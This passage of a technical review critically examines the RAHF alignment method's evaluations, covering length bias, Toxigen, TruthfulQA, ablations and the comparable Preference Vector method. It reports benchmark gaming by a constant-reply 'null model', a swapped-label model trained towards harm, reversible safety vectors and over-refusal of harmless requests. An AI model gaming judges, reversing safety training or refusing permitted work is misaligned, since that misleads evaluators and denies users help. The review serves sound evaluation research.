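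The developers of AlpacaEval have since added a correction for length. They fit a logistic regression that predicts which answer the judge will prefer from three things: which model wrote it, how much longer it is than the reference answer, and how hard the instruction is. In simplified form,

log-odds of a win = quality of the model + effect of the length difference + effect of the instruction

They then set the length difference to zero and recompute the win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference's. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, this raises the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.93 to 0.98. Version 2.0 of the benchmark also replaced text-davinci-003 with a much stronger opponent, a preview version of GPT-4. This matters for RAHF because Mistral with plain fine-tuning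 already wins 87% of its comparisons against the old opponent, which leaves little room to tell better models apart.

Snorkel AI, a data company, reported that the length adjustment lowered its own entry's score from 34.9 to 30.0. That 4.9-point drop is larger than SCIT's lead over DPO, though the two figures aren't on the same scale because Snorkel AI's model faced the stronger opponent.

Papers now commonly control for length when reporting helpfulness results. For example, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports length-controlled gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 alongside MT-Bench scores. Length control doesn't stop AlpacaEval from being gamed, however. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by the software vendor Klu, an adversarial "null model" that gives the same reply to every prompt ranks at the top of the leaderboard data.

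Liu and colleagues reported only raw win rates against text-davinci-003, although the length correction came out several months before the ACL version. They submitted their Mistral model to the public leaderboard, and AlpacaEval's code repository records the addition of "Mistral-7B+RAHF-DUAL+LoRA". The leaderboard shows the average length of that model's answers beside its win rate. The submission doesn't cover the DPO baseline, so the important comparison, between the answer lengths of the two models, is still missing.

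### Replications and later use

Liu and colleagues released their code and asked a colleague who didn't know the method to install and run it. The colleague got almost identical results. This is more than many papers offer, and it shows that someone else can run the code. But rerunning the same code with the same settings would also reproduce any weakness in the PPO baseline. To test whether RAHF outperforms the baselines, another group would need to tune the baselines afresh, train each method several times and control for response length.

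Nobody outside the original team appears to have published such a test as of October 2026. Later papers don't appear to use RAHF as a baseline either, though a small comparison in an appendix would be easy to miss. This is a little surprising given the claim that RAHF beats both RLHF and DPO, and it means all the numbers above come from a single source.

Later papers mention RAHF mostly in surveys of related work. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes it as aligning models "faster and cheaper than traditional fine-tuning". The comparison with traditional fine-tuning is doubtful, since RAHF's first step is itself full fine-tuning of one or two models. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) groups RAHF with several methods that act on hidden states to align models with preferences, and concludes that these methods can match strong baselines.

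PaLRS, a method from the same family, offers some outside support for RAHF's general idea. According to *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, PaLRS extracts steering vectors from preference pairs without any training, and it reportedly matched or beat DPO on mathematical reasoning and code generation. A program can check the answers to those tasks, so longer or more polished answers can't win on style. However, PaLRS has no equivalent of RAHF's preference training or final LoRA, so its results don't test either.

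## Results on harmlessness and truthfulness

RAHF's preferred instruction lists harmless, safe and ethical alongside helpful, but Liu and colleagues tested helpfulness far more thoroughly. The first version of their paper has no separate score for harmlessness, because the volunteers and GPT-4 both judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness in a single choice. The results therefore don't show whether a response won because it was more useful and no less safe, or because it was safer but less useful.

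The reward-model scores also combine helpfulness and harmlessness in a single number. Liu and colleagues scored each method's answers with the reward model from their PPO baseline and with a public one trained on the same Anthropic dataset. On the public model's scale, PPO scored 1.11, Dual 0.91, DPO 0.55 and SCIT 0.42 when each model always chose its most probable next token. SCIT scored below DPO here but did much better than DPO when GPT-4 was the judge. The scores don't show whether this difference between the two judges' results comes from helpfulness or harmlessness.

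Anthropic collected the dataset in two parts, one of ordinary requests for help and one of attempts to provoke harmful answers. Separate win rates for the two parts would have given rough measures of helpfulness and harmlessness, though with 200 test prompts in total, each part would have had few. The example questions in the first version, such as the one about the circus, don't show whether the model is harmless, because a good assistant would answer all of them.

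### Toxigen: recognising hateful statements

The ACL version adds one test related to harmlessness, accuracy on Toxigen. In *ToxiGen* (2022), Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half of the statements are toxic and half are benign. They wanted to improve toxicity classifiers, which tended to flag any sentence that mentioned a minority group and to miss hateful sentences without slurs. About 98% of the statements contain no slurs or swearing. A typical hard case is a claim that some group was bred for sport and entertainment.

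Researchers usually test a language model on such data by asking it whether a statement is hateful and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Liu and colleagues don't name the part of the dataset they used, but all six of their scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 940, the size of the human-annotated test set in the public release.

| Method | Toxigen accuracy, % | Correct answers out of 940 |
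|---|---|---|
| RAHF-SCIT | 67.45 | 634 |
| DPO | 59.26 | 557 |
| RAHF-Dual | 50.85 | 478 |
| Preferred-SFT | 49.89 | 469 |
| RLHF-PPO | 48.62 | 457 |
| HIR | 43.09 | 405 |

SCIT gets 77 more statements right than DPO. This gap is more than three standard errors of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which statements were chosen. Dual, Preferred-SFT and PPO all score close to the 50% that random guessing would give.

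HIR's score is about four standard errors below 50%, and guessing would almost never score that low. HIR may have given nearly the same answer every time, which was right for about 43% of the statements. If so, always giving the opposite answer would score about 57%, barely below DPO's 59.26, and SCIT would be the only method that clearly learnt to tell the statements apart. The base model's score is missing, so the base model may already have been able to do this, and the other methods may have made it worse.

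SCIT and Dual differ by almost 17 points despite using the same instructions, base model and α, which is a problem for any general claim about RAHF. One plausible reason is that SCIT's first step trains a model to classify responses, while Dual's only trains two models to imitate them. But the final SCIT model never gets that training directly, so this explanation holds only if the difference vectors transfer the ability to classify responses.

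### Recognising harm and behaving harmlessly

Toxigen tests whether a model can judge existing statements, not what the model writes itself. A model that correctly labels a sentence as hateful may still write a similar one when a user asks for it. A model may also label badly even if it refuses every harmful request. Toxigen doesn't cover weapons, fraud or self-harm either.

Liu and colleagues report none of the tests needed to measure harmlessness. These tests should at least check whether the model declines harmful requests, including adversarial prompts written to get round its training. They should also check whether it answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

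The omission matters more for RAHF than for some other methods. The preferred instruction combines helpful and harmless in a single paragraph, so there is only one difference vector, with one strength. When someone asks for dangerous information, the two qualities call for different answers, and the method has no setting for which takes priority. Multiplying the contrast by 5 could make the model refuse too much or comply too readily. Dual raises a further concern because it records only the first 64 tokens of each response. Qi and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed how easily a user can bypass safety training that mostly affects an answer's opening words.

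### TruthfulQA: a large gain with several possible causes

On TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions, the base model scored 42.71, DPO 50.51, RAHF-Dual 52.14 and RAHF-SCIT 52.34. These are MC2 scores. According to *No One Size Fits All* (2026), MC2 gives the model several true and several false answers and measures the share of the total probability it assigns to the true ones. Zou and colleagues instead reported MC1, which scores the model on picking the one true answer.

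Suppose a question has two true answers, to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and two false answers with 0.03 and 0.01. The MC2 score is 0.03 / 0.07, or 43%. If the probability of the first false answer falls to 0.02, the score rises to 0.03 / 0.06, or 50%. That is roughly the improvement from the base model to DPO, yet no true answer is more probable than the most probable false one. MC2 also doesn't measure what the model would write if asked the question.

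RAHF's instructions may well have caused the gain. Two of the four sentences in the preferred instruction are about accuracy, and the last one forbids sharing false information "under any circumstances". The dispreferred instruction calls for untruthful and fabricated answers. Zou and colleagues' LoRRA experiment had already raised MC1 scores using this kind of contrast without preference data. SCIT's TruthfulQA score also kept rising with α after its AlpacaEval score had begun to fall. This is consistent with a larger α pushing the model harder towards the instruction's wording while making its answers worse.

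However, DPO used no such instruction and still gained 7.80 points, about four-fifths of SCIT's gain of 9.63. The preference data may therefore explain most of the improvement, with RAHF adding less than two points. Both explanations could hold, since either the instructions or the data might produce most of the gain alone. Keeping the instructions but skipping the preference training would show how much the instructions can do. Liu and colleagues trained such a model but don't report its TruthfulQA score. Rerunning the whole pipeline with every mention of truth removed from the two instructions would show how much of the gain remains without them.

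Test questions in the training data may also have raised the TruthfulQA scores. UltraFeedback originally included some queries from TruthfulQA, which later releases removed. If Liu and colleagues used the original release, every method that used the preference pairs, including DPO and both RAHF variants, was trained on some of the test questions. That would inflate their scores relative to the base model's.

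MC2 scores can rise a lot without training. *SH2* (2024) describes a change to how a model chooses its next token that raised LLaMA2-7B's MC2 score from 43.39 to 57.07. This 13.68-point gain is larger than RAHF's, from almost the same starting score. The same change raised MC1 by only 5.5 points.

*HalluLens* (2025) points out that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or outdated. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) cites a finding by Turner and Kurzeja that a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no rules, can reach almost 80% without reading the question, so the wording of the options must reveal many of the answers. True answers on TruthfulQA often contradict the question's premise or say that nothing special happens, and RAHF's preferred instruction tells the model to explain what is wrong with a question that isn't coherent. A model that has learnt to favour such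 replies could score higher on TruthfulQA without knowing any more facts.

### Preference Vector: separate models for separate goals

A similar method shows what the missing safety tests might look like. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025; published in 2026 at the European chapter of the ACL in Rabat), Liang, Hsu and colleagues also train models on opposite preferences, but they subtract one model's weights from the other's instead of subtracting activations.

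They start with a model fine-tuned on Alpaca and use PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which each pair of responses carries one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. For each goal they train two models with DPO, one on the original labels and one with the labels swapped, so that the second learns to prefer the worse response. This gives four models. Subtracting the weights within each pair gives two preference vectors:

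φ_helpful = θ_helpful+ − θ_helpful−

φ_harmless = θ_harmless+ − θ_harmless−

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. The final model adds both vectors to the base model, each with its own strength η:

θ_final = θ_base + η_helpful φ_helpful + η_harmless φ_harmless

The addition takes seconds and needs no GPU, so users can change either strength without retraining. Liang and colleagues set both to 1 by default.

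They tested the method on LLaMA-3.2-3B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each goal they collected 900 prompts and had GPT-4o grade the answers out of 10. The harmlessness prompts included harmful requests and messages that real users had sent to a chatbot. They also had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how far each answer to TruthfulQA's 817 harmless questions amounted to a refusal. Perspective API, a toxicity detector from Google, scored the language of the answers. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B:

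| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal of harmless questions | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Vector | 6.09 | 8.04 | 0.101 | 0.047 |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 0.212 | 0.069 |
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 0.189 | 0.066 |
| DPO-safe-first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 0.067 | 0.046 |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 0.065 | 0.051 |

Safe-RLHF trains one model with reinforcement learning to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. Reward Soup trains a separate PPO model for each goal and averages their weights. The last two are DPO methods that combine both goals into one ranking. Preference Vector is more helpful than the two reinforcement learning methods and somewhat less harmless, and it refuses about half as many harmless questions. It is far more harmless than the other DPO methods.

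Liang and colleagues describe the method's harmlessness as comparable to that of the baselines. GPT-4o's grades support this on LLaMA-3.1-8B, but on Mistral, GPT-4o gave Preference Vector 7.36 and Reward Soup 8.70. The gap on LLaMA-3.1-8B is wider when harmlessness is scored by a separate model trained on the dataset's own labels, with 3.25 for Preference Vector and 5.57 for Reward Soup.

The low refusal score doesn't hold for every model either. Preference Vector scored 0.164 on LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.263 on Mistral, where it would refuse about one harmless question in four. In one printed example of the problem, someone designing a game about robbing a convenience store asks how the players could realistically escape. The base model gives suggestions, while the model with both vectors replies that a game can't include any form of cruel behaviour.

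Perspective API and GPT-4o rank the methods in almost opposite orders. The two reinforcement learning methods have the highest harmlessness grades but also the most toxic language, although the differences in toxicity are small. A toxicity detector responds to offensive wording, so it can miss polite instructions for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Toxigen has the same limitation as a measure of harmless behaviour.

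Liang and colleagues also built preference vectors from PPO models instead of DPO models. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, harmlessness rose from 3.25 to 5.93 on the scoring model's scale and helpfulness rose from 2.00 to 2.47. But the refusal score also rose, from 0.101 to 0.698, so the PPO version refused about seven in ten harmless questions. On Mistral, the refusal score reached 0.825. RAHF has no published refusal score, and a harmlessness score would be hard to interpret without one.

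In a small ranking study, volunteer students broadly agreed with GPT-4o. On helpfulness, Preference Vector won 77.5% of comparisons and Reward Soup won 38.4%. On harmlessness, Preference Vector won 52.2% and Reward Soup won 58.6%. GPT-4o penalized excessive caution less than the students did. For example, it favored a reply that called trying to make an ex-partner regret a break-up "unethical and illegal", and the students did not.

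### Comparison with RAHF-Dual

RAHF-Dual and Preference Vector follow the same plan but make different choices at almost every step.

| Step | RAHF-Dual | Preference Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | One overall label per pair | Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Opposed models | Supervised fine-tuning on preferred or dispreferred responses | DPO with normal or swapped labels |
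| What gets subtracted | Hidden states, token by token | Weights, once |
| Instructions | A good and a bad assistant | None |
| Transfer to the base model | 2,500 training steps for a LoRA | Addition |
| Strength | Set before the LoRA training | Set when the weights are added |

DPO with swapped labels should push the opposed models further apart than Dual's fine-tuning does, because Dual's dispreferred model only imitates the losing responses. The swapped-label model learns to rank the worse response above the better one, so it trains on the difference between them. This method deliberately produces a harmful model. When Liang and colleagues asked how to traffic people by force or deception, the model trained towards harm suggested spreading false news of a safe haven.

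The two subtractions are more closely related than they look. Let h(θ) be the hidden state that a model with weights θ computes for some token, and let φ = θ₊ − θ₋ be the weight difference between the two opposed models. If all the weight changes are small, hidden states change roughly in proportion to them, so

h(θ_base + ηφ) ≈ h(θ_base) + η [ h(θ₊) − h(θ₋) ]

The right side is RAHF's training target with η in place of α. The bracketed term is the difference between two models' activations on the same input, which is the model effect in Dual's difference vectors. Adding the weights moves the hidden states by about the model effect at every layer, with no further training. Dual also adds the instruction effect, restricts its targets to the middle layers and fits the shift into a low-rank update. No experiment shows whether these additions improve on weight addition alone. The approximation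 gets worse as the changes grow, so we can conclude little from it about RAHF at α = 5. Preference Vector's scores peaked near η = 1.

Liang and colleagues tested whether the opposed model is needed by adding only the change learnt from the normal labels. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, this lowered the harmlessness score from 3.25 to 1.27 and the helpfulness score from 2.00 to 1.45. They conclude that the opposed model contributes something distinct. In support, they report that the cosine similarity between the two changes ranged from −0.47 to −0.71 across models and goals, whereas exact opposites would give −1.

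The scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because subtracting the negative change also lengthens the vector. If the two changes have equal length and a cosine similarity of −0.7, their difference is about 1.8 times as long as either one. The positive-only model may have done worse only because its vector was shorter. Doubling that vector's length would have tested this. RAHF's comparison of Dual with Preferred-SFT has a similar flaw, since Dual multiplies its contrast by 5 and Preferred-SFT has no equivalent setting.

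Preference Vector took 4 hours to train on eight H100 processors, compared with 19 for Safe-RLHF and 31 for Reward Soup, which both use reinforcement learning, and 1 for each of the DPO baselines. A preference vector is as large as the model, about 16 GB for 8 billion weights at two bytes each, while RAHF's LoRA can fit in a few megabytes. Liang and colleagues show that subtracting a harmlessness vector instead of adding it reverses its effect, so anyone who has the vector could use it to make a model more harmful. They recommend safety checks before any release.

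RAHF could pursue helpfulness and harmlessness separately without changing its mechanism. Training one Dual pair on the helpfulness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF and another on its harmlessness labels would give two sets of difference vectors and two LoRAs, each with its own strength. Their effects would probably not stay fully separate. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and psychological counselling to those for helpfulness and harmlessness. With all four, the helpfulness score fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and the harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67, though both stayed well above the base model's 0.25 and −2.27. Adding only the counselling vector pushed the honesty score below the base model's.

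## What the activation difference encodes

Liu and colleagues treat the difference vector as a direction from dispreferred to preferred activity. The subtraction doesn't guarantee this, because it cancels only what the two runs have in common, and at least four things can differ between them.

The instructions differ in wording as well as in the qualities they list. The preferred paragraph describes what responses "should" be and the dispreferred one what they "might" be, and only the preferred paragraph has a separate closing sentence that forbids false information. The first training step then adds to the activation difference whatever the models learnt about people's preferences from the labelled pairs, along with regularities of length, tone or format that accompany the labels without being the reason for them. For example, if stronger models wrote the more accurate answers in UltraFeedback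 and also used more headings, GPT-4 could choose those answers for their accuracy, and a model trained on the labels would still learn to use headings. Finally, RAHF-Dual trains two models separately, so their hidden states can come to differ for reasons unrelated to preference.

We can't tell from a high win rate which of these RAHF has transferred to the final model, because longer answers and better answers may both win more often.

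### Skipping the preference training

Both versions of the paper include an ablation relevant to the effect of the instructions' wording. It keeps the two instructions and the final LoRA training but skips the first step, in which models learn from the preference labels, so the difference vectors come from the base model. This is LoRRA with RAHF's instructions, and whatever it achieves comes from the wording and what the base model already knew.

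| Measure | LoRRA | LoRRA-Pref | RAHF-SCIT | RAHF-Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version: team's own reward model | 1.460 | – | 1.102 | 1.677 |
| First version: public reward model | 0.566 | – | 0.416 | 0.909 |
| First version: GPT-4 win rate | 0.830 | – | 0.827 | 0.869 |
| ACL version: MT-Bench | 4.407 | 5.219 | 5.506 | 5.736 |

In the first version, LoRRA, which skips the preference training, did no worse than SCIT. The reward-model scores in the table are for greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token. LoRRA also beat SCIT on both reward models at each of the four sampling temperatures Liu and colleagues tried. With GPT-4 as judge, LoRRA and SCIT differed by less than one prompt out of 200. Dual led LoRRA by about eight prompts, roughly one standard error. Liu and colleagues claim that both RAHF variants beat every competitor except PPO under GPT-4,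 but SCIT did not beat LoRRA.

LoRRA also beat DPO, which used all the labels, by 35 prompts. Either the labels contributed little on this test, or GPT-4 favoured qualities, such as fuller answers, that a paragraph about good assistants brings out without labels. The volunteers did not compare LoRRA with anything, so the only evidence on this point comes from automatic judges.

LoRRA was also steadier than Dual and SCIT under sampling. Higher temperatures make a model choose improbable tokens more often, which exposes weaknesses that don't appear under greedy decoding. Between greedy decoding and a temperature of 1, LoRRA's score on the team's own reward model stayed between 1.40 and 1.46. Dual's fell from 1.677 to 1.357, below LoRRA's, and SCIT's fell from 1.102 to 0.882. One possible reason is that LoRRA takes its vectors from the same model it shifts, while RAHF transfers vectors from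 one model to another. On the public reward model, Dual stayed ahead at every temperature.

The ACL version reverses the result. On MT-Bench, LoRRA scored 4.407, lower than every baseline in that table, including HIR at 4.541. SCIT scored 1.1 points higher than LoRRA, and Dual 1.3 points higher. The uncertainty on a difference between two scores is about 0.3 points, so the SCIT and Dual gaps are too large to dismiss. No MT-Bench score is reported for the base model, so LoRRA may have improved that model a little or made it worse.

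LoRRA-Pref, which scored 5.219, complicates this. It is presumably the same procedure run on a model already fine-tuned on preferred responses. If so, plain fine-tuning on those responses recovers 0.8 of the 1.1 points that separate LoRRA from SCIT. SCIT still leads LoRRA-Pref by 0.29 points and Dual leads it by 0.52, gaps that are within the noise or not far outside it. LoRRA-Pref also scored 0.45 points above Preferred-SFT, which suggests that the wording contributes something beyond the data, though a single run of each can't establish this.

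### What changed between the two versions

One obvious difference between the two versions is the base model. The first version's base model was trained on Alpaca, whose example answers came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained on human feedback. The base model had therefore been trained to imitate a good assistant and to follow many kinds of written instructions, so a paragraph describing a good assistant could change its activations a lot. The ACL version's base model was trained on Anthropic's conversations, where the text before an answer is mostly a person's question and rarely a description of how to behave, so the same two paragraphs may have had much less effect on it.

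The tests also changed. In the first version, GPT-4 compared answers with the preferred responses in Anthropic's dataset, many of which are short, so an instruction that makes answers more specific and better supported could win easily. MT-Bench tests maths, code and consistency across follow-up answers, skills that a description of a good assistant can't supply. The ACL version also applied the repetition penalty to every method. It replaced Dual's LoRA with full fine-tuning in the first step, which probably enlarged the contrast between the two models.

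All of this changed at once, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one change. The first version is fair evidence that the wording alone can produce most of the effect when the base model already follows instructions well, and the ACL result is fair evidence that it can't when the base model is weaker and the questions are harder. Running LoRRA and SCIT from both base models on both sets of questions would separate the effects of these two changes.

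Vector length also confounds the comparison between LoRRA and SCIT. A base model whose activations barely change with the instructions produces short vectors, so LoRRA's targets are smaller shifts than SCIT's at the same α. If SCIT's vectors were three times as long as the base model's and pointed the same way, LoRRA at α = 15 would have the same targets as SCIT at α = 5, and SCIT's first step would only have lengthened the vectors. A fair ablation would rescale LoRRA's vectors to the length of SCIT's, or try LoRRA with several values of α. Training that teaches new content should change the vectors' direction as well as their length, so comparing the angles of the two sets would test for this with even less compute.

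Another ablation would remove the wording and keep the data. SCIT's first step uses the two paragraphs as labels for the two kinds of response, and in principle any two labels would do. If "mode A" and "mode B" replaced the paragraphs throughout, the words could contribute nothing, so the difference would have to come from the preference pairs. The same test for Dual would give both models no instruction. If these versions performed as well as the originals, the list of fourteen qualities would be unnecessary. LoRRA measures the effect of the wording alone, but without this ablation the effect of the data alone is unknown.

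### What preference labels teach

If the first step does teach something, its content depends on what the raters favoured, which varies between datasets. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven preference datasets with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. In every dataset, a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of what a black-box model could predict about which response would win. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, apparently an earlier account of the same work, describes how the method turns each response into an embedding (a vector summarising its text), finds features in the embeddings and keeps those that predict the raters' choices. Across six datasets, five to ten concepts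 accounted for much of the signal. One such concept was answering in several paragraphs with headers.

That example concerns format, and a model can follow it without becoming more helpful. Preferences also differ between datasets. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour jokes and informality, while the annotators of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset tend to vote against them. Users of LMArena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. The researchers relabelled the harmful examples in that data, which improved the safety of the resulting models by 37% with no loss in general performance.

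These findings fit poorly with RAHF's instructions. The preferred paragraph asks for interesting and agreeable answers as well as harmless ones, and it stays the same whatever data the first step uses. In the first version, that data came from annotators who disliked jokes. A model trained on Reddit votes with the same paragraph would learn that a "good, respectful and honest assistant" is informal and funny. So after SCIT's first step, the paragraph's meaning to the model depends partly on what the raters rewarded. Changing the dataset would change the difference vector even if the instructions stayed the same.

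The activation difference could encode a habit such as length even though both runs process the same response, because hidden states also determine what the model expects next. At the end of each sentence, the model assigns some probability to the token that ends the answer. If the preferred responses in the training data were longer, this probability should be lower under the preferred instruction, and the difference vector at the full stop would encode a tendency to keep writing, which the final LoRA would then learn. Comparing the probability of the ending token at each full stop under the two instructions would easily detect this effect. If RAHF's answers do turn out to be longer, the effect would also help explain why judges who like longer answers favour RAHF.

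### Separating Dual's two effects

The earlier split of Dual's difference vector into an instruction effect and a model effect is flawed because the result depends on whether the instruction or the model changes first. Swapping instructions may change the activations more in one model than in the other.

A two-by-two experiment avoids this. Each response goes through both models under both instructions, which takes four runs instead of two. The three-entry example needs only one new value, the dispreferred model's hidden state under the preferred instruction:

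| | Preferred instruction | Dispreferred instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | (0.9, −0.2, 1.1) | (0.7, 0, 1.1) |
| Dispreferred model | (0.5, 0, 1.1) | (0.4, 0.1, 1.1) |

RAHF uses only the top left and bottom right cells. Swapping the instruction changes the preferred model by (0.2, −0.2, 0) but the dispreferred model by only (0.1, −0.1, 0). Averaging over the two models gives an instruction effect I, and averaging over the two instructions gives a model effect M:

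I = ½ { [ P(p⁺) − P(p⁻) ] + [ D(p⁺) − D(p⁻) ] }

M = ½ { [ P(p⁺) − D(p⁺) ] + [ P(p⁻) − D(p⁻) ] }

Adding I and M cancels P(p⁻) and D(p⁺) and leaves P(p⁺) − D(p⁻), which is Dual's difference vector v. In the example, I is (0.15, −0.15, 0) and M is (0.35, −0.15, 0), so v is (0.5, −0.3, 0). The model effect, M, is the larger of the two in this case.

Liu and colleagues never report the two effects, I and M, separately. Their lengths at each layer and token position would show how much each contributes to Dual's signal. Training one final model on I, one on M and one on the full vector v would show which effect matters. I and M would be rescaled to the length of v so that all three signals are equally strong. The first-step models saw no instructions during training, so I should resemble the vectors that LoRRA extracts from the base model. If it does, LoRRA's poor score in the ACL version would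 suggest that Dual gets most of its benefit from M.

M still contains both preferences and drift. To measure drift alone, a researcher could shuffle the labels so that each of the two models trains on a random mixture of winning and losing responses. The models would then have trained on different examples, but the examples would not differ systematically in quality. If the difference between the models' activations were nearly as large as M, most of M would be drift. This test would require repeating Dual's first step once.

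### Traces that fine-tuning leaves in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied the same kind of difference as M, but held the instruction fixed and changed the model. They examined 33 models fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about baking cakes, risky financial advice or a game about hiding a word. They trained the 20 false-fact models themselves and took the other 13 from earlier research. The models came from seven base models of 1 to 32 billion weights. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the training topic, subtracted the hidden states at the middle layer, and averaged the differences across texts for each of the first five tokens.

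The averaged activation differences contained the topic each model was trained on. In one demonstration, the researchers added the scaled difference to the activations of the model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The reply began with a pitch for tripling one's risk to make returns. The researchers also decoded the averaged differences into related words and sample outputs, gave these to an agent built on GPT-5, and asked it to work out what each model had learnt. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad objective for 91% of them, while an agent without the differences identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

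The difference also affected the models' behaviour. Minder and colleagues replaced each fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with those of the original model. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data, but made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. The researchers interpret the difference as a form of overfitting, since a model can lower its loss by always representing a theme that every training example shares.

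These results suggest that the model effect in RAHF carries information about the training data, but how much is less clear. In the same experiments, broad fine-tuning in the style of chat training left "minimal or no detectable traces", and mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the narrow training data lowered the agents' average grade to a failing level. Dual's two models are closer to the chat-trained case because UltraFeedback covers many topics. They also trained on the same queries, so any trace of a shared topic cancels when RAHF subtracts one model's activations from the other's.

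Anything that nearly all the winning responses share and the losing ones lack could survive. By Minder and colleagues' account of overfitting, a model that trains only on longer and tidier answers could lower its loss by representing "long and tidy" at every token, and the dispreferred model would do this less. Their method for finding traces might miss this, because it looks for words connected with a topic, and no particular word signals a longer answer. With their other tool, one could average the difference between Dual's two models over unrelated web text and add it to the base model while it answers ordinary questions, which would make any constant habit visible in the answers.

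The study also cites earlier work showing that fine-tuned models stay close to their starting point in weight space and that some directions linked to behaviour remain the same before and after instruction tuning. This makes a shared feature space likely for Dual, whose models start from one base, but doesn't guarantee one. One of the three models in the replacement test, Gemma 3 1B, had drifted so far from its original that replacing activations along almost any direction did some damage. The only way to find out whether the feature space is shared for LLaMA2-7B is to measure it.

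### The limits of a single pair of instructions

Contrast-based vectors can also go wrong when one model supplies both sides. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 datasets of two-option questions about traits such as sycophancy. For each dataset, they averaged the difference between the activations at the answer that shows the trait and at the one that doesn't. They then added this vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how far the model leaned towards the trait, using the gap between the logits of the two options. They call the slope of this gap against the strength steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait when it should push towards it.

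In several datasets, the vector moved almost half of the questions in the wrong direction, which the average slopes didn't show. Suppose that six questions out of ten have a slope of 2 and four have a slope of −1. The mean is 0.8, even though the vector is counterproductive for the last four. RAHF's scores are also averages, so an AlpacaEval win rate doesn't show which answers the shift improved and which it made worse.

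Part of the variation came from irrelevant features. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the trait went with "A" or "B", and with "Yes" or "No", so that the letters and words would cancel in the average. Despite this balancing, the models were easier to steer towards one letter or word than the other, and which one depended on the dataset.

RAHF avoids this trap because it compares the same response tokens in both runs and has no answer letters. But Tan and colleagues at least balanced the features they could think of, while RAHF uses the same preferred and dispreferred paragraphs for every query. Training the final LoRA on thousands of responses averages out the peculiarities of individual responses, but not those of the two paragraphs. If the phrase "role consistent" or the difference between "should" and "might" affects hidden states in some unintended way, that effect is in every vector,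 multiplied by 5. Writing twenty versions of each paragraph and drawing a pair at random for each example would dilute these effects and show how much the final scores depend on the exact wording.

Steering also weakened when Tan and colleagues added system or user messages that encouraged or discouraged a trait. The vectors generally still worked, but did poorly for some concepts. They generalised best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and changed prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that looks for the causes of these failures in activation patterns, summarises the result as showing that vectors work best when the model already shows the behaviour without steering.

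This is a good argument for RAHF's first step, which teaches a model the behaviour before extracting a vector for it. But RAHF then applies the shift to the base model, which didn't have that training. Much the same datasets were also easy or hard to steer in both chat models, so steerability seems to depend more on the concept than on the model. That suggests testing RAHF's fourteen qualities one at a time. Some may have no clear direction, in which case the combined vector would contain little of them even though the paragraph lists them.

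### Why the t-SNE plot cannot show a better direction

In the ACL version, Liu and colleagues also plot hidden states from layer 22, taken at the last token, and argue from the plot that RAHF moves the model in a better direction. The plot uses t-SNE, which represents vectors with thousands of entries as points on a page. t-SNE converts each vector's distances to the others into probabilities of being neighbours, then moves the points until their distances on the page produce similar probabilities.

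t-SNE usually keeps vectors that were close together close on the page, but it doesn't preserve direction. The fit depends only on distances between points, so rotating or reflecting the plot gives an equally good one. A cluster to the right of the base model's in one plot could be to the left in another. The gaps between clusters mean little too, because t-SNE sets a separate distance scale for each point according to how crowded its surroundings are. Two clusters twice as far apart on the page needn't be twice as far apart in the model.

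The plot also confounds the model with the instruction, which the two-by-two experiment is meant to separate. Only the dispreferred model received the dispreferred instruction, while the others received the preferred one, so its points could form a separate group because of its weights, the instruction, or both. The plot doesn't measure quality either. At most, it shows that different models, given these inputs, have distinguishable hidden states at one token and one layer, which is above the layers whose hidden states RAHF trained on.

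A simple, direct measurement would be to subtract the base model's hidden state from the final model's on responses outside the training set, then compute the cosine similarity between this shift and the difference vector. If the shift were (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the vector (0.5, −0.3, 0), the similarity would be 0.97, and the LoRA would have learnt to move almost exactly in the intended direction. Determining whether that direction is better would still require evaluating the answers.

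### Reading a preference and causing one

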